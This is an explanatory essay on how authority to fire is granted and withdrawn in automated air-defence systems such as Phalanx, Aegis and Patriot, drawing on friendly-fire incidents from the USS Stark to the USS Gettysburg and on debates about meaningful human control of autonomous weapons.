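On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and did not fire. The crew had known about the aircraft for some time, but Iraq was not an enemy of the United States and its pilots often flew over the Gulf. Automatic mode would have removed the need for the crew to recognise the attack in its last seconds. The gun might still have failed to stop the missiles, because they came from near the bow and the gun was at the stern, where the ship's own structure limited its field of fire. Automatic mode in peacetime would also have risked firing on airliners or neutral warplanes nearby.

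The opposite error occurred on 25 February 1991. Iraqi forces on the coast of Kuwait fired a Silkworm missile at a group of ships that included the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that misleads a missile's radar. In the usual account, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode, took the chaff for a target and fired, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the missile. The Jarrett's mode is not firmly established. If the usual account is right, self-destructing rounds would probably not have hit the Missouri.

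On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice. The ship's Phalanx fired on the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators reportedly found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft had left the gun's engagement area. If so, a person approved the shot and the gun still engaged the wrong object. The officer's approval could protect the aircraft only if the officer knew what the gun was about to shoot at, and a C-RAM operator who certifies a target needs the same knowledge.

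### Recent use

In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile in the Red Sea, reportedly with its Phalanx. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* called it the first reported use of the gun by a Navy warship in that campaign. The missile reportedly came within about a mile of the ship, roughly 5 seconds from impact at 300 m/s. A defence official declined to tell The War Zone how the ship had shot it down, so the gun's mode is unknown.

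The land version is also still in service. DVIDS's *Land Phalanx Weapon System Crew Optimizes Defense Capabilities* (2025) shows a crew preparing to calibrate one in July 2025 in the US Central Command area, which includes the Middle East. In its 2022 manual, the Army planned to replace it with a newer system for use against drones, cruise missiles and shells, which would extend the practice beyond targets that can be identified by their falling paths.

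It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the land gun performs. Soldiers credit it with saving lives, and Raytheon calls it "proven in battle". But Defense Industry Daily reported in 2020 that Taiwan had dropped a plan to buy three after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation testing data existed. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board published the number of flights and mistaken engagements in one war. The physics of shells makes it reasonable to expect that C-RAM makes few mistakes, but outsiders can't check this without similar figures.

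## How authority to fire is withdrawn

A C-RAM crew may fire without asking anyone higher up, because a shell would land before an answer arrived. Commanders who pass authority down that far also need ways to take it back. Some of these remove a crew's permission to fire, others stop the machine from firing by itself, and one stops a ship from launching anything. Most have no effect on a missile already in flight.

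### The means, from slow to fast

The order in the table is approximate. It follows from how many people have to act before the change takes effect.

| Means | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter weapons control status | Permission to fire on some kinds of track, for every unit the status covers | Self-defence, shots that a higher authority orders, missiles in flight |
| Cease fire | Further shots at one track | Tracking, fire on other tracks, missiles in flight |
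| Hold fire | Firing and, where possible, the missiles in flight | Tracking |
| Leaving automatic mode or deactivating a doctrine statement | The machine's authority to fire by itself | The crew's authority to fire by hand, missiles in flight |
| Engage hold | The machine's authority to fire on one track | Automatic fire on every other track, missiles in flight |
| Aborting a missile | One shot already fired | Authority to fire again |
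| Cutting the firing circuit | The ability to launch, even in self-defence | Missiles in flight |

A stricter weapons control status reaches the most units but is slow, because the order has to get to all of them and crews in automatic mode must then also change their weapons' settings. Changing the mode takes seconds but affects only one ship or battery. Crews also have to suspect the system itself before changing its mode, whereas they can order an engage hold if they doubt just one track.

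### The fire control orders

A headquarters can send fire control orders by voice or electronically. The U.S. Army defined five in its 2020 manual:

- **Engage** directs or authorizes units or weapon systems "to attack a designated target".
- **Cover** tells a unit "to assume a posture that will allow engagement of a target". The unit must report that it is tracking the target and ready to fire.
- **Engage hold** "prevents automatic engagement of the specified target by the system" when the system is in automatic mode. Missiles in flight may continue to intercept. Only Patriot and THAAD, an Army system for use against ballistic missiles, have this order.
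- **Cease fire**, or cease engagement, directs units to "stop the firing sequence against a designated target". Units may continue to track, and missiles already in flight may continue to intercept.
- **Hold fire** is "an emergency fire control order used to stop firing". If it is technically possible, the unit must prevent missiles already in flight from intercepting.

An officer who calls "cease fire" when a missile is heading for a friendly aircraft has, by definition, allowed the missile to continue, although in ordinary English the order sounds at least as strong as "hold fire". The difference makes sense given the purpose of each order. Commanders normally use cease fire to stop two units from shooting at the same track, and engage hold to stop the system from starting a second engagement before the first is over. In both cases the first missile should still hit its target. Hold fire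 is for protecting friendly and neutral aircraft, which the first missile should not hit.

A commander who has doubts about a track can stop the engagement and order the unit to cover the track instead. If the track turns out to be hostile, the unit is still following it and needs only one more order to fire.

### The Fire Inhibit Switch

On Aegis ships, crews can cut the circuit that launches the weapons. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that they do this with a key in the Fire Inhibit Switch. Inserting the key turns on a red light. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green, and only then can the ship's weapons fire. When the light is red or the key is out, Captain Galluch said, there is "no voltage that can be applied to light the wick".

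In the demonstration at Dahlgren, the key was at red when the sailors activated Auto-Special and still at red when the simulated threat appeared. The tactical action officer turned it to green on Galluch's order, the missiles launched, and he turned it back at once. Scharre mentions an order to turn the key to green but none to turn it back, so the officer needed the captain's order to allow a launch but apparently not to prevent another.

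The ship fires when a track meets an active Auto-Special statement and the key is at green. A software setting such as the engagement mode changes whether a track meets an active statement, and it depends on the same computer that may have made the mistake. It also depends on operators remembering which mode they are in, which the director in the F/A-18 shootdown may have forgotten. Turning the key away from green breaks a wired connection, which works regardless of the computer's assessment of a track, and a light shows the key's state.

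Because K is separate, a crew can keep its statements loaded and active while the ship cannot fire. This protects harmless tracks as effectively as leaving the statements off, and the crew could study any false matches that occurred with the key at red and correct the statements. In a real attack, they would have to turn a key instead of setting up an engagement from the beginning.

The key has two weaknesses. A ship with the key at red can't defend itself, so an officer has to be within reach of the key and recognise the attack in time. The key also does not select a target. With Auto-Special active, turning it to green releases fire on every track that meets a statement at that moment, so an officer who turns it because of one missile may also launch at a friendly jet that nobody noticed had met the conditions.

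### An error noticed ten seconds after launch

Turning the key back to red does not affect a missile that has already been launched. The crew at Dahlgren had a separate button for that, and the missile they aborted disappeared from the radar a few seconds after they pressed it.

In this invented example, two friendly jets fly towards a ship at 250 m/s, the second 5 km behind the first, and the computer wrongly treats both as missiles. It fires automatically at anything it treats as a missile that comes within 40 km. The interceptors average 1,000 m/s, so each takes 40,000 / (1,000 + 250) = 32 seconds to reach its jet.

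| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The computer fires at the first jet |
| 10 | A pilot calls on the radio, and the crew realise the mistake |
| 20 | The second jet comes within 40 km, and the computer fires at it |
| 32 | The first missile hits |
| 52 | The second missile hits |

Suppose the unit has every control in the earlier table and the crew use only one of them. No real unit has them all, because engage hold belongs to Patriot and THAAD and the key belongs to Aegis. The delays are also invented.

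| What the crew or commander does | Takes effect at | First jet | Second jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the status to weapons hold | 40 s | Lost | Lost |
| Orders cease fire on the first jet | 14 s | Lost | Lost |
| Puts an engage hold on the first jet | 13 s | Lost | Lost |
| Leaves automatic mode | 15 s | Lost | Saved |
| Turns the key to red | 12 s | Lost | Saved |
| Aborts the first missile | 15 s | Saved | Lost, unless the crew abort the second missile too |
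| Orders hold fire, and the crew turn the key and abort | 17 s | Saved | Saved |

The two orders that name a single track fail because the crew apply them to the jet they know about. The last row works because a hold fire order to the crew requires them to use two controls, one for the missile in the air and one for the missile still on the ship.

The deadlines differ as well. The key saves the second jet only if the crew notice the error within 18 seconds. An abort saves the first jet if they notice within 27 seconds, and the second missile can be aborted until second 47. Between seconds 20 and 47, only an abort helps. At shorter range there is almost no time to abort. If the computer had fired at 10 km, the missile would have arrived in 8 seconds, leaving the crew 3 seconds to notice.

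Whether a crew can abort after launch depends on the missile. In January 2020 a crew of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* reports that specialists told a Canadian government team the operator could probably have stopped the missile at any point before it hit by ending the radar guidance. The evidence suggests that he did not. The specialists also thought it possible that the second missile, which the system had reported as a failure, flew on unguided with its fuse already armed. Ending radar guidance may also not be enough to make a missile miss if it steers with its own seeker, as the newer Patriot interceptors do.

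### The USS Gettysburg

Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second missed. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

The Navy investigation reported in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) shows that people can be slow to use controls that work in seconds. Both launches occurred between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled an enemy cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly fire incident spread, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease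 fire. At the speed in the example above, a missile would cover nearly 300 km in that time.

The second jet's crew had a little longer to react than the first. They saw the explosion, then another missile launching and turning towards them, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They switched on the afterburners and decided to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed a plane-length or two behind them and exploded in the water. Within days, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the ship had switched off the missile's guidance. The published accounts don't establish that it did, and the pilot's manoeuvres may have been enough to make the missile miss.

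A hold fire order depends on someone believing that the track is friendly. People on the Gettysburg thought that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and they expected the data link and IFF to be working, though both had been failing for weeks. The U.S. Navy listed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, meaning that people did not press their doubts hard enough. More controls would not have helped, because the crew saw no reason to use them. A standing instruction to stop all firing on a credible friendly fire call, before checking it, could have helped. However, an enemy who learned of this rule could exploit it by imitating the call.

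### When a unit loses contact

A headquarters can withdraw authority to fire by order only while it can reach the unit. The Army tries to maintain contact with a PACE plan, which lists a primary, alternate, contingency and emergency method of communication. The alternate and contingency methods must not depend on the primary. If three methods each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three are down together 0.1% of the time. If all three run through one relay that fails 10% of the time, the unit is cut off at least 10% of the time.

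When a unit loses voice, data link and tactical chat with its higher headquarters, it enters what the Army calls autonomous operations. Its commander then "assumes full responsibility for control of weapons" under the last orders received, so authority to fire passes to the commander instead of lapsing. A battery that was under centralized control can now fire with only its own commander's approval. But it has also lost the headquarters' view of the wider airspace, and no hold fire order can reach it. The only remaining controls are local ones, such as the mode, the launchers and the abort.

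In the Iranian unit that shot down Flight 752, an operator who could not reach the coordination centre and had received no order to fire was "not authorised to fire", according to the Iranian investigation quoted by World of Aviation. The Forensic Team notes that the operator's superiors had never delegated that authority to him, so there was none to withdraw. He fired anyway. His unit had tried to report the target within 30 seconds of detecting it, but the recorded data indicate that the message never arrived, according to Janes. The unit's equipment was also misaligned, so the airliner seemed to be coming from the south-west. The coordination centre had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier and might have recognised the error.

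The American rule might not have authorized that shot either, because one unanswered message is not the loss of all communications, and a US crew would have had to try the other methods first. But if every link had been down, an American commander could have fired on a track that met the hostile criteria without breaking any rule about approval.

### Grants that expire and grants that persist

A commander could also grant authority that expires unless someone renews it. The authority then ends without a message, even if the radio fails. Expiry also guards against outdated orders. For example, a commander may be right to declare weapons free, but two hours later friendly aircraft may return through the area without the battery knowing, and the order would no longer be right.

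If a battery's authority to fire lapsed whenever it lost contact, an attacker could disarm it by jamming its communications and then send in aircraft. Under the American rule, a jammed battery can still fire. The argument for this rule is weaker because contact is often lost without any enemy action. The Forensic Team found no evidence of jamming in the Iranian case and thought that overloaded command systems might explain the failure.

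How long a grant should last depends on how quickly orders go out of date and how likely an attack is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a status stays right for six hours on average, so the chance that it is wrong t hours after the last contact is 1 − e^(−t/6). While it is wrong, the battery's mistaken shots cost 10 lives an hour on average, mostly because of the small chance of hitting an airliner. If the battery may not fire, attacks on what it defends cost 3 lives an hour. Expiry does less harm than persistence once

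10 × (1 − e^(−t/6)) > 3,

which is after about 2.1 hours. In a quiet sector where attacks would cost only half a life an hour, the grant should end after about 18 minutes. In a sector under heavy attack, where they would cost 12, it should never end. The commander has to choose the period before the outage, without knowing which of these situations the battery will be in.

An expiry time can reduce a battery's authority to fire without ending it. A commander can, for example, declare weapons free until 18:00 and weapons tight after that. A battery that lost contact at 17:00 could fire on unidentified tracks until 18:00 but not afterwards. The order would also have to specify whether the cut-off commander may label aircraft as hostile without approval from headquarters. If not, the battery could do little against aircraft under weapons tight except defend itself.

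An order that authorizes fire only until a set time still relies on the crew to obey it, and the Iranian operator broke a clear rule. Commanders could enforce the limit physically, for instance with a timer that cuts the firing circuit. That would have stopped an operator like him, but it would also stop a battery whose commander could see a real attack coming and had no way to ask for more time.

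## Whether setting the rules in advance counts as human control

A battery that has lost its radio link may fire hours later on the last order it received. An Aegis ship with an Auto-Special statement active goes further, because it can fire without anyone acting at the time, under a rule the captain approved before anyone knew which tracks would meet it. Whether a person controls that shot matters beyond the ship, because US policy on autonomous weapons and the UN talks about them both depend on what counts as human control.

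### The argument and its premises

The argument that rules set in advance do amount to control has five premises:

1. The commander chooses the rule.
2. The commander understands what the weapon will do under it.
3. The commander can foresee the circumstances in which it will apply.
4. The commander can withdraw it.
5. The commander answers for the results.

If all five hold, an automatic shot carries out a decision that a person made, and the computer adds only speed.

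Ship captains also set rules in advance for matters other than weapons. Before going to bed, a captain writes orders for the night, such as turning away from any ship that will pass within a mile. The officer who turns the ship at 3 a.m. is carrying out the captain's decision. An Aegis doctrine statement puts a computer in the officer's place. The comparison is imperfect because an officer can notice that an order makes no sense in a particular case and wake the captain.

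Aegis, as Scharre describes it in *Army of None*, is the best example for the argument. The people who write and test the doctrine statements also fight the ship, so all five premises look plausible there.

Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once commanded the force policing the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, offers a broader defence. His paper *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* covers autonomous weapons in general, with Phalanx among its examples. He argues that because people write the algorithms, they can build the law of war into them beforehand, and the machine then applies the same standard every time, without the stress, hunger and lack of sleep that distort decisions in combat. Part of his case is that autonomous weapons can't be indiscriminate because by definition they select targets. This step is weak because a weapon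 can select the wrong target, as Patriot did when its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

Landmines show that the first premise isn't enough. Whoever lays a mine also chooses a rule in advance, roughly "explode when something heavy steps here". But the mine can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer, it may stay active for decades, and the person who laid it usually can't switch it off. Few people would say this person controls whom it kills ten years later. An Aegis statement tests several properties of a track, may run for only a few hours, and has no effect once an officer turns the key to red. These differences fall under the other premises, so the argument depends on them.

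### Choosing and understanding the rule

A captain who approves a statement is approving a description of targets. In the earlier invented example, the captain chose to fire on anything low, fast, close and silent on IFF, and the computer launched two missiles at a friendly jet with a dead transponder because it fitted that description. Critics can fairly say that nobody decided to fire on the jet, since the captain had decided only on the rule.

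People who fire by hand also act on descriptions, and a captain who orders a shot at "the fighter diving at us" may hit an airliner. But a person who decides at the time can use anything known about that particular track, including a voice on the radio, whereas the computer can use only the properties that its rules test. Advance rules therefore give the most control where a few measurable properties separate attackers from everything else, as they do for falling shells.

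The second premise requires the captain to know what a statement will do given the ship's condition that day. Montgomery's interviews suggested that many operators don't know how statements interact. Equipment faults can also change a statement's effect without changing its wording. The War Zone reported that the IFF system on the USS Gettysburg had several intermittent faults and that the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. A Navy officer said the Navy later found the IFF problem "across the board," not only on cruisers.

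Suppose a statement has the system fire only on tracks that give no friendly IFF reply. If the system misses the reply of one friendly aircraft in 1,000, then one of every 1,000 that meet the statement's other conditions is at risk. If it misses one reply in ten, 100 are at risk. The captain has approved the same words in both cases. He could require a working IFF system before anyone activates the statement, but somebody would have to notice the fault and tell him.

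### Foreseeing the circumstances

For the argument to hold, the captain needs to know roughly what kinds of traffic will be near the ship while the statement is active, but doesn't need to foresee each track, which no captain can do. Short activation periods help because less can change.

Events on the Gettysburg in the hours before the shootdown show how quickly such knowledge can go out of date. According to the news article *Five minutes of chaos*, the carrier launched its planned strikes at about 5 p.m. The data link that shared the positions of friendly aircraft was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. The Houthis, the armed group in Yemen targeted by the strikes, responded sooner than the Navy expected, so commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain told investigators that the change had surprised him, and he had called his superiors to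 object. By 11:25 p.m. people on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

If the captain had approved an automatic rule at 5 p.m. on the assumption that no friendly jets would be near the carrier after 11 p.m., that assumption could have been reasonable then but was false by the time of the shootdown. A person approving each shot at 11:25 p.m. could in principle have known that friendly jets were still nearby, but the people on the Gettysburg held the same false belief.

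The cruiser's crew was also poorly prepared to predict the traffic. The ship had operated with the carrier's group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and the crew took no part in planning that day's strikes, according to The War Zone. An Aegis captain who meets the third premise on a long patrol with a familiar group may not meet it three days after rejoining a group.

### Bode and Watts on the operator's role

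In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international politics scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts challenge the conclusion that people remain in control. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied five failures in detail: the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 by the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in Iran in 2020.

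Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators can't deliberate about a shot, because the systems work too fast, the tasks are too complex and the demands on operators are too great. Control has also come to mean less over time, as armed forces handed one task after another to machines. To show what operators have lost, they describe the anti-aircraft gunners of the Second World War, who kept an enemy aircraft in their sights while the gunsight corrected their aim. They date the weakening of control to supersonic aircraft and more advanced missiles. They conclude that the operator's remaining role is both minimal and impossibly complex, which fits Hawley's finding that supervisors with little to do struggle to catch a rare error.

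Bode and Watts use five levels of control, based on work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The last column of the table adds the nearest Aegis setting.

| Level | The person's part | Bode and Watts's label | Nearest Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Deliberates about a specific target before starting the attack | In the loop | Manual |
| b | Chooses from targets that the program suggests | In the loop | Semi-Auto |
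| c | Approves a target that the program has selected | On the loop | Auto SM |
| d | Has a limited time to veto the program's attack | On the loop | Auto-Special |
| e | None | Out of the loop | None |

At level c a person must act before each shot, which most writers would call "in the loop". Bode and Watts class it as "on the loop" because they think that, at machine speed, approval becomes a veto with a time limit. An operator with ten seconds has little time to ask whether the target is right and will tend to approve unless something looks wrong. Levels c and d still differ when nobody reacts, because the weapon then fires only at level d.

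This bears on the fourth premise. A captain can withdraw an Aegis statement in a second by turning a key, but someone must first have a reason to turn it. The power to withdraw gives the captain a lot of control over how long a rule applies but very little over a single shot that takes five seconds. Defenders of advance rules can accept this because they think the captain exercises control by deciding to activate the statement, but Bode and Watts can't, because they consider control at the moment of use decisive.

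Bode and Watts hold that control at that moment is meaningful only if operators (1) understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, (2) understand the situation, and (3) can scrutinise the system's choice instead of over-trusting it. Operators should also be able to abort. A captain who reviews a statement for weeks with test results in hand may meet the first and third conditions better than an operator with 14 seconds, so on those two the standard can favour rules set in advance. Only the second condition clearly depends on deciding at the time.

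Bode and Watts chose the five cases because something went wrong, so the cases show how operators can lose control but not how often it happens. They also acknowledge that training will not solve every problem and that human control over specific targeting decisions will have limits. If several missiles arrive at 850 m/s, a crew that had to meet all three conditions for each one would be hit.

Their historical claim is stronger. They argue that decades of practice, without public debate, set the norm for how small an operator's role may become. As evidence, they cite groups that campaign for limits on autonomous weapons but don't object to air defence systems. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of such groups, gave three reasons in 2020: these systems work within tight limits, they target munitions instead of people, and humans can override them. These reasons fit C-RAM well,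 but not a Patriot battery in 2003 or an Aegis ship that expects enemy jets, where the computer has to distinguish crewed aircraft from missiles and crews have little time to override it.

### Answering for the result

The fifth premise supports the argument less than it seems to. A captain is accountable for a ship that runs aground while he is asleep, so being accountable for an event doesn't show that he controlled it. Accountability matters mainly because it gives commanders a reason to be careful about the rules they approve.

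Accountability has worked unevenly even as an incentive. The Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, and no one was punished for the Patriot shootdowns. The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain about a month after its shootdown, but officials declined to say publicly what other action they had taken. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) describes the released report on that shootdown as the most heavily redacted of four the Navy published that day, so outsiders can't tell how far responsibility reached beyond the captain.

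Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the carrier's group, given the state of its equipment and its proficiency. The same reasoning applies to automatic fire. If a captain approves a statement on a ship with faulty IFF, the officer who sent the ship to sea in that condition shares the responsibility.

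### A human decision at the Vincennes

Control in advance is open to many objections, but the two known cases in which an Aegis ship destroyed a harmless aircraft do not support the conclusion that having a person decide on each shot would be safer.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield also used by Iran's air force. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew had told their captain.

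| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and rising |
| IFF | A civilian code | A military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The system's data were essentially right. The investigators thought that the military code probably came from another aircraft near Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his IFF equipment set to query that area. Once someone had called the track an F-14, others interpreted the later data to match, which the investigators blamed on stress and unconscious distortion of the data. The crew had been told to expect Iranian fighters and were in a gun battle, and the year before, the crew of the USS Stark had waited too long to defend themselves.

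The ship's displays made the error easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it as a number on a small display and compare several readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The investigators recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens.

The captain, Will Rogers, made the decision himself and turned the firing key. He had told his superior that he intended to fire, and the superior agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The crew sent radio warnings and got no answer. Rogers then let the aircraft come closer than he had planned before firing. This was a model engagement by most standards of human control, because two senior officers were involved, there were several minutes to think, and Rogers deliberately delayed. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and judged that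 it was no threat.

Whether an automatic rule would have spared the airliner depends on which rule the captain had chosen. Under statement A in the earlier invented example, the computer fires without human action on tracks that fly below 100 m and faster than 250 m/s. The airliner was at about 3,700 m and flying at about 195 m/s, so it met neither condition. It could have met statement B, which covers higher and slower aircraft, because a civilian code doesn't mark an aircraft as friendly. Under B the computer would have prepared a shot and waited for a person to approve it, and on that day the people would probably have approved. A captain who feared F-14s could also have written an Auto-Special statement for aircraft, and the computer would then have fired regardless of what the crew expected.

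### A human decision on the Gettysburg

Scharre was right when he wrote in 2018 that no similar Aegis incident had followed the Vincennes. The Gettysburg shootdown came six years later, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) confirms that the cruiser fired on two friendly jets by mistake.

The published accounts of the investigation don't state the ship's engagement mode, but they treat the shots as the captain's decision. The investigators found that the decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. The ship's tactical picture showed the two jets as unknown, and the watch took them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had been firing.

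The data were worse than on the Vincennes. Besides the faults in IFF and the data link, the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. An earlier article in The War Zone pointed out that the Gettysburg had one of the most modern versions of Aegis, far more capable than the Vincennes's, but this didn't help a crew that didn't know some of its equipment had failed. Breaking Defense reports that investigators also found that the crew had trusted too much in what the ship's technology showed them.

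Information outside the computer could have saved the jets. *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) reports that investigators concluded that people on watch across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told the outlet that superiors are obliged to override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. Human safeguards at several levels failed together, mainly because people didn't share what they knew.

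It is unclear whether automatic fire would have done better. A jet approaching a carrier normally flies much slower than 250 m/s, so a speed condition like the one in statement A might have excluded it. But the condition would have worked only if the ship was tracking the jet accurately, which isn't certain given the reduced radar coverage.

### When a person's approval helps

Requiring a person to approve each shot protects friendly aircraft only when that person's errors differ from the computer's. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers. During a campaign, 10,000 friendly tracks and 100 attackers come near a ship. The ship's rule correctly matches every attacker but wrongly matches 10 of the friendly tracks.

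| Who decides | Friends fired on | Attackers not engaged in time |
|---|---|---|
| The computer, under the rule | 10 | 0 |
| The computer selects, and a person who sees only its display rejects one wrong match in ten | 9 | 10 |
| The computer selects, and a person with separate information rejects nine wrong matches in ten | 1 | 25 |
| A person without the rule, who under stress mistakes one friend in 500 for an attacker | 20 | 40 |

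The approval step in the second row lets ten more attackers through and saves one friendly aircraft. In the third row, the operator can check the flight schedule or call the pilot, which takes longer but saves nine friendly aircraft. The Vincennes resembles the fourth row, since the crew formed a belief that the recorded data contradicted. On the Gettysburg, the people deciding had the same faulty picture as the computer, although others nearby had better information.

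The two cases show that a human decision doesn't guarantee safety, but they can't show whether automatic fire is safer. Captains leave automatic doctrine off for months at a time, so there has been little opportunity for it to go wrong. If Aegis ships had Auto-Special active for 1% of the time during which a mistaken shot was possible, and it were exactly as error-prone as human decisions, the chance that two mistakes would both happen under human decision would be 0.99², or 98%. If it had been active for half of that time, the chance would still be 25%.

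The same caution applies to Deptula's claim that automatic target recognition can significantly reduce misidentification. He gives reasons to expect this, such as sensors that can watch a target for a long time, but no error rates. Patriot's record suggests the opposite for aircraft that look like missiles on radar.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy largely accepts that a person can exercise control in advance. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each shot, and because it covers commanders as well as operators, the judgement can come from someone who set the rules hours earlier.

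The US government explained the phrase in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. It called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, types of warfare and situations. It also said that people must be involved in the decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand. An Aegis captain who approves a statement, activates it for a raid and limits it to one sector has made all of those decisions.

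The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the supervised type with a human on the loop and the "semi-autonomous" type with a human in the loop. Auto-Special and Patriot's automatic mode therefore fall under the supervised type, and Auto SM and Patriot's semiautomatic mode under the semi-autonomous type.

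Senior officials must normally review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before the forces receive it. The Department exempts supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or vehicle, or an occupied base, against attacks too sudden or too large for people to handle, as long as the weapons target equipment and not people. The exemption describes much of what Aegis, Patriot and C-RAM do, which partly supports Bode and Watts's view that air defence has set the standard for what is acceptable, although here the Department wrote the standard down.

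The rest of the policy is meant to make the argument's premises true. It requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic tests, and training and procedures for each system. Those who authorize or operate a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, does not cover cyberspace capabilities or systems that aren't weapons.

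The Department issued the directive in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023, and does not appear to have published a later version. According to Breaking Defense, the rewrite lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the rewrite a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 text, since the new version kept the phrase about human judgement unchanged.

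The criticism is partly fair, because an operator with a three-second veto and an officer who studies each target for ten minutes could both satisfy the wording, depending on what someone considers appropriate. But the crew of the Vincennes would have satisfied even a stricter rule requiring a human decision before each shot. The wording ensures that people have an opportunity to judge, and how well they judge depends on the testing, training and displays.

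### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The United Nations debate on autonomous weapons has centred since 2013 on "meaningful human control", a term that the British organisation Article 36 introduced. A group of government experts discusses them in Geneva under a 1980 treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. Bode and Watts found a growing consensus there that a machine must not use lethal force without any human supervision, but no agreement on what makes control meaningful.

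A 2019 publication from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and a 2020 joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, tried to break human control into parts. Both include limits on the weapon itself, such as which types of target it may attack, limits on where and for how long it may operate, and requirements for human supervision. Neither treats technical limits as sufficient by themselves. An Aegis statement can satisfy many of the first two kinds of limit, so this approach counts advance rules toward human control but also requires a supervisor who understands the system and can switch it off.

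The ICRC set out its own position in May 2021. It recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and those that target human beings. For all others it proposed several limits:

- Targets should be objects that are military by nature.
- The duration, area and scale of use should let people judge and control each attack.
- Forces should use the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
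- People should supervise effectively and be able to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

The position accepts part of the argument for control in advance, because a commander sets limits on targets, time and area beforehand. But it treats these limits as additions to supervision. C-RAM firing at a shell over an empty perimeter would probably comply. An Aegis ship under a busy airway, as in the Strait of Hormuz in 1988, would have trouble meeting the limit on civilians even if its doctrine statements were well written.

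Governments disagree about whether such limits belong in a treaty. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on states to conclude one by 2026. Deptula argues that Russia and China would ignore a treaty while the United States bound itself, and he prefers deterrence, international guidelines and confidence-building measures between states. The expert group has a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference of the 1980 treaty in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposed definition of human control.

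## Permission settings for AI agents

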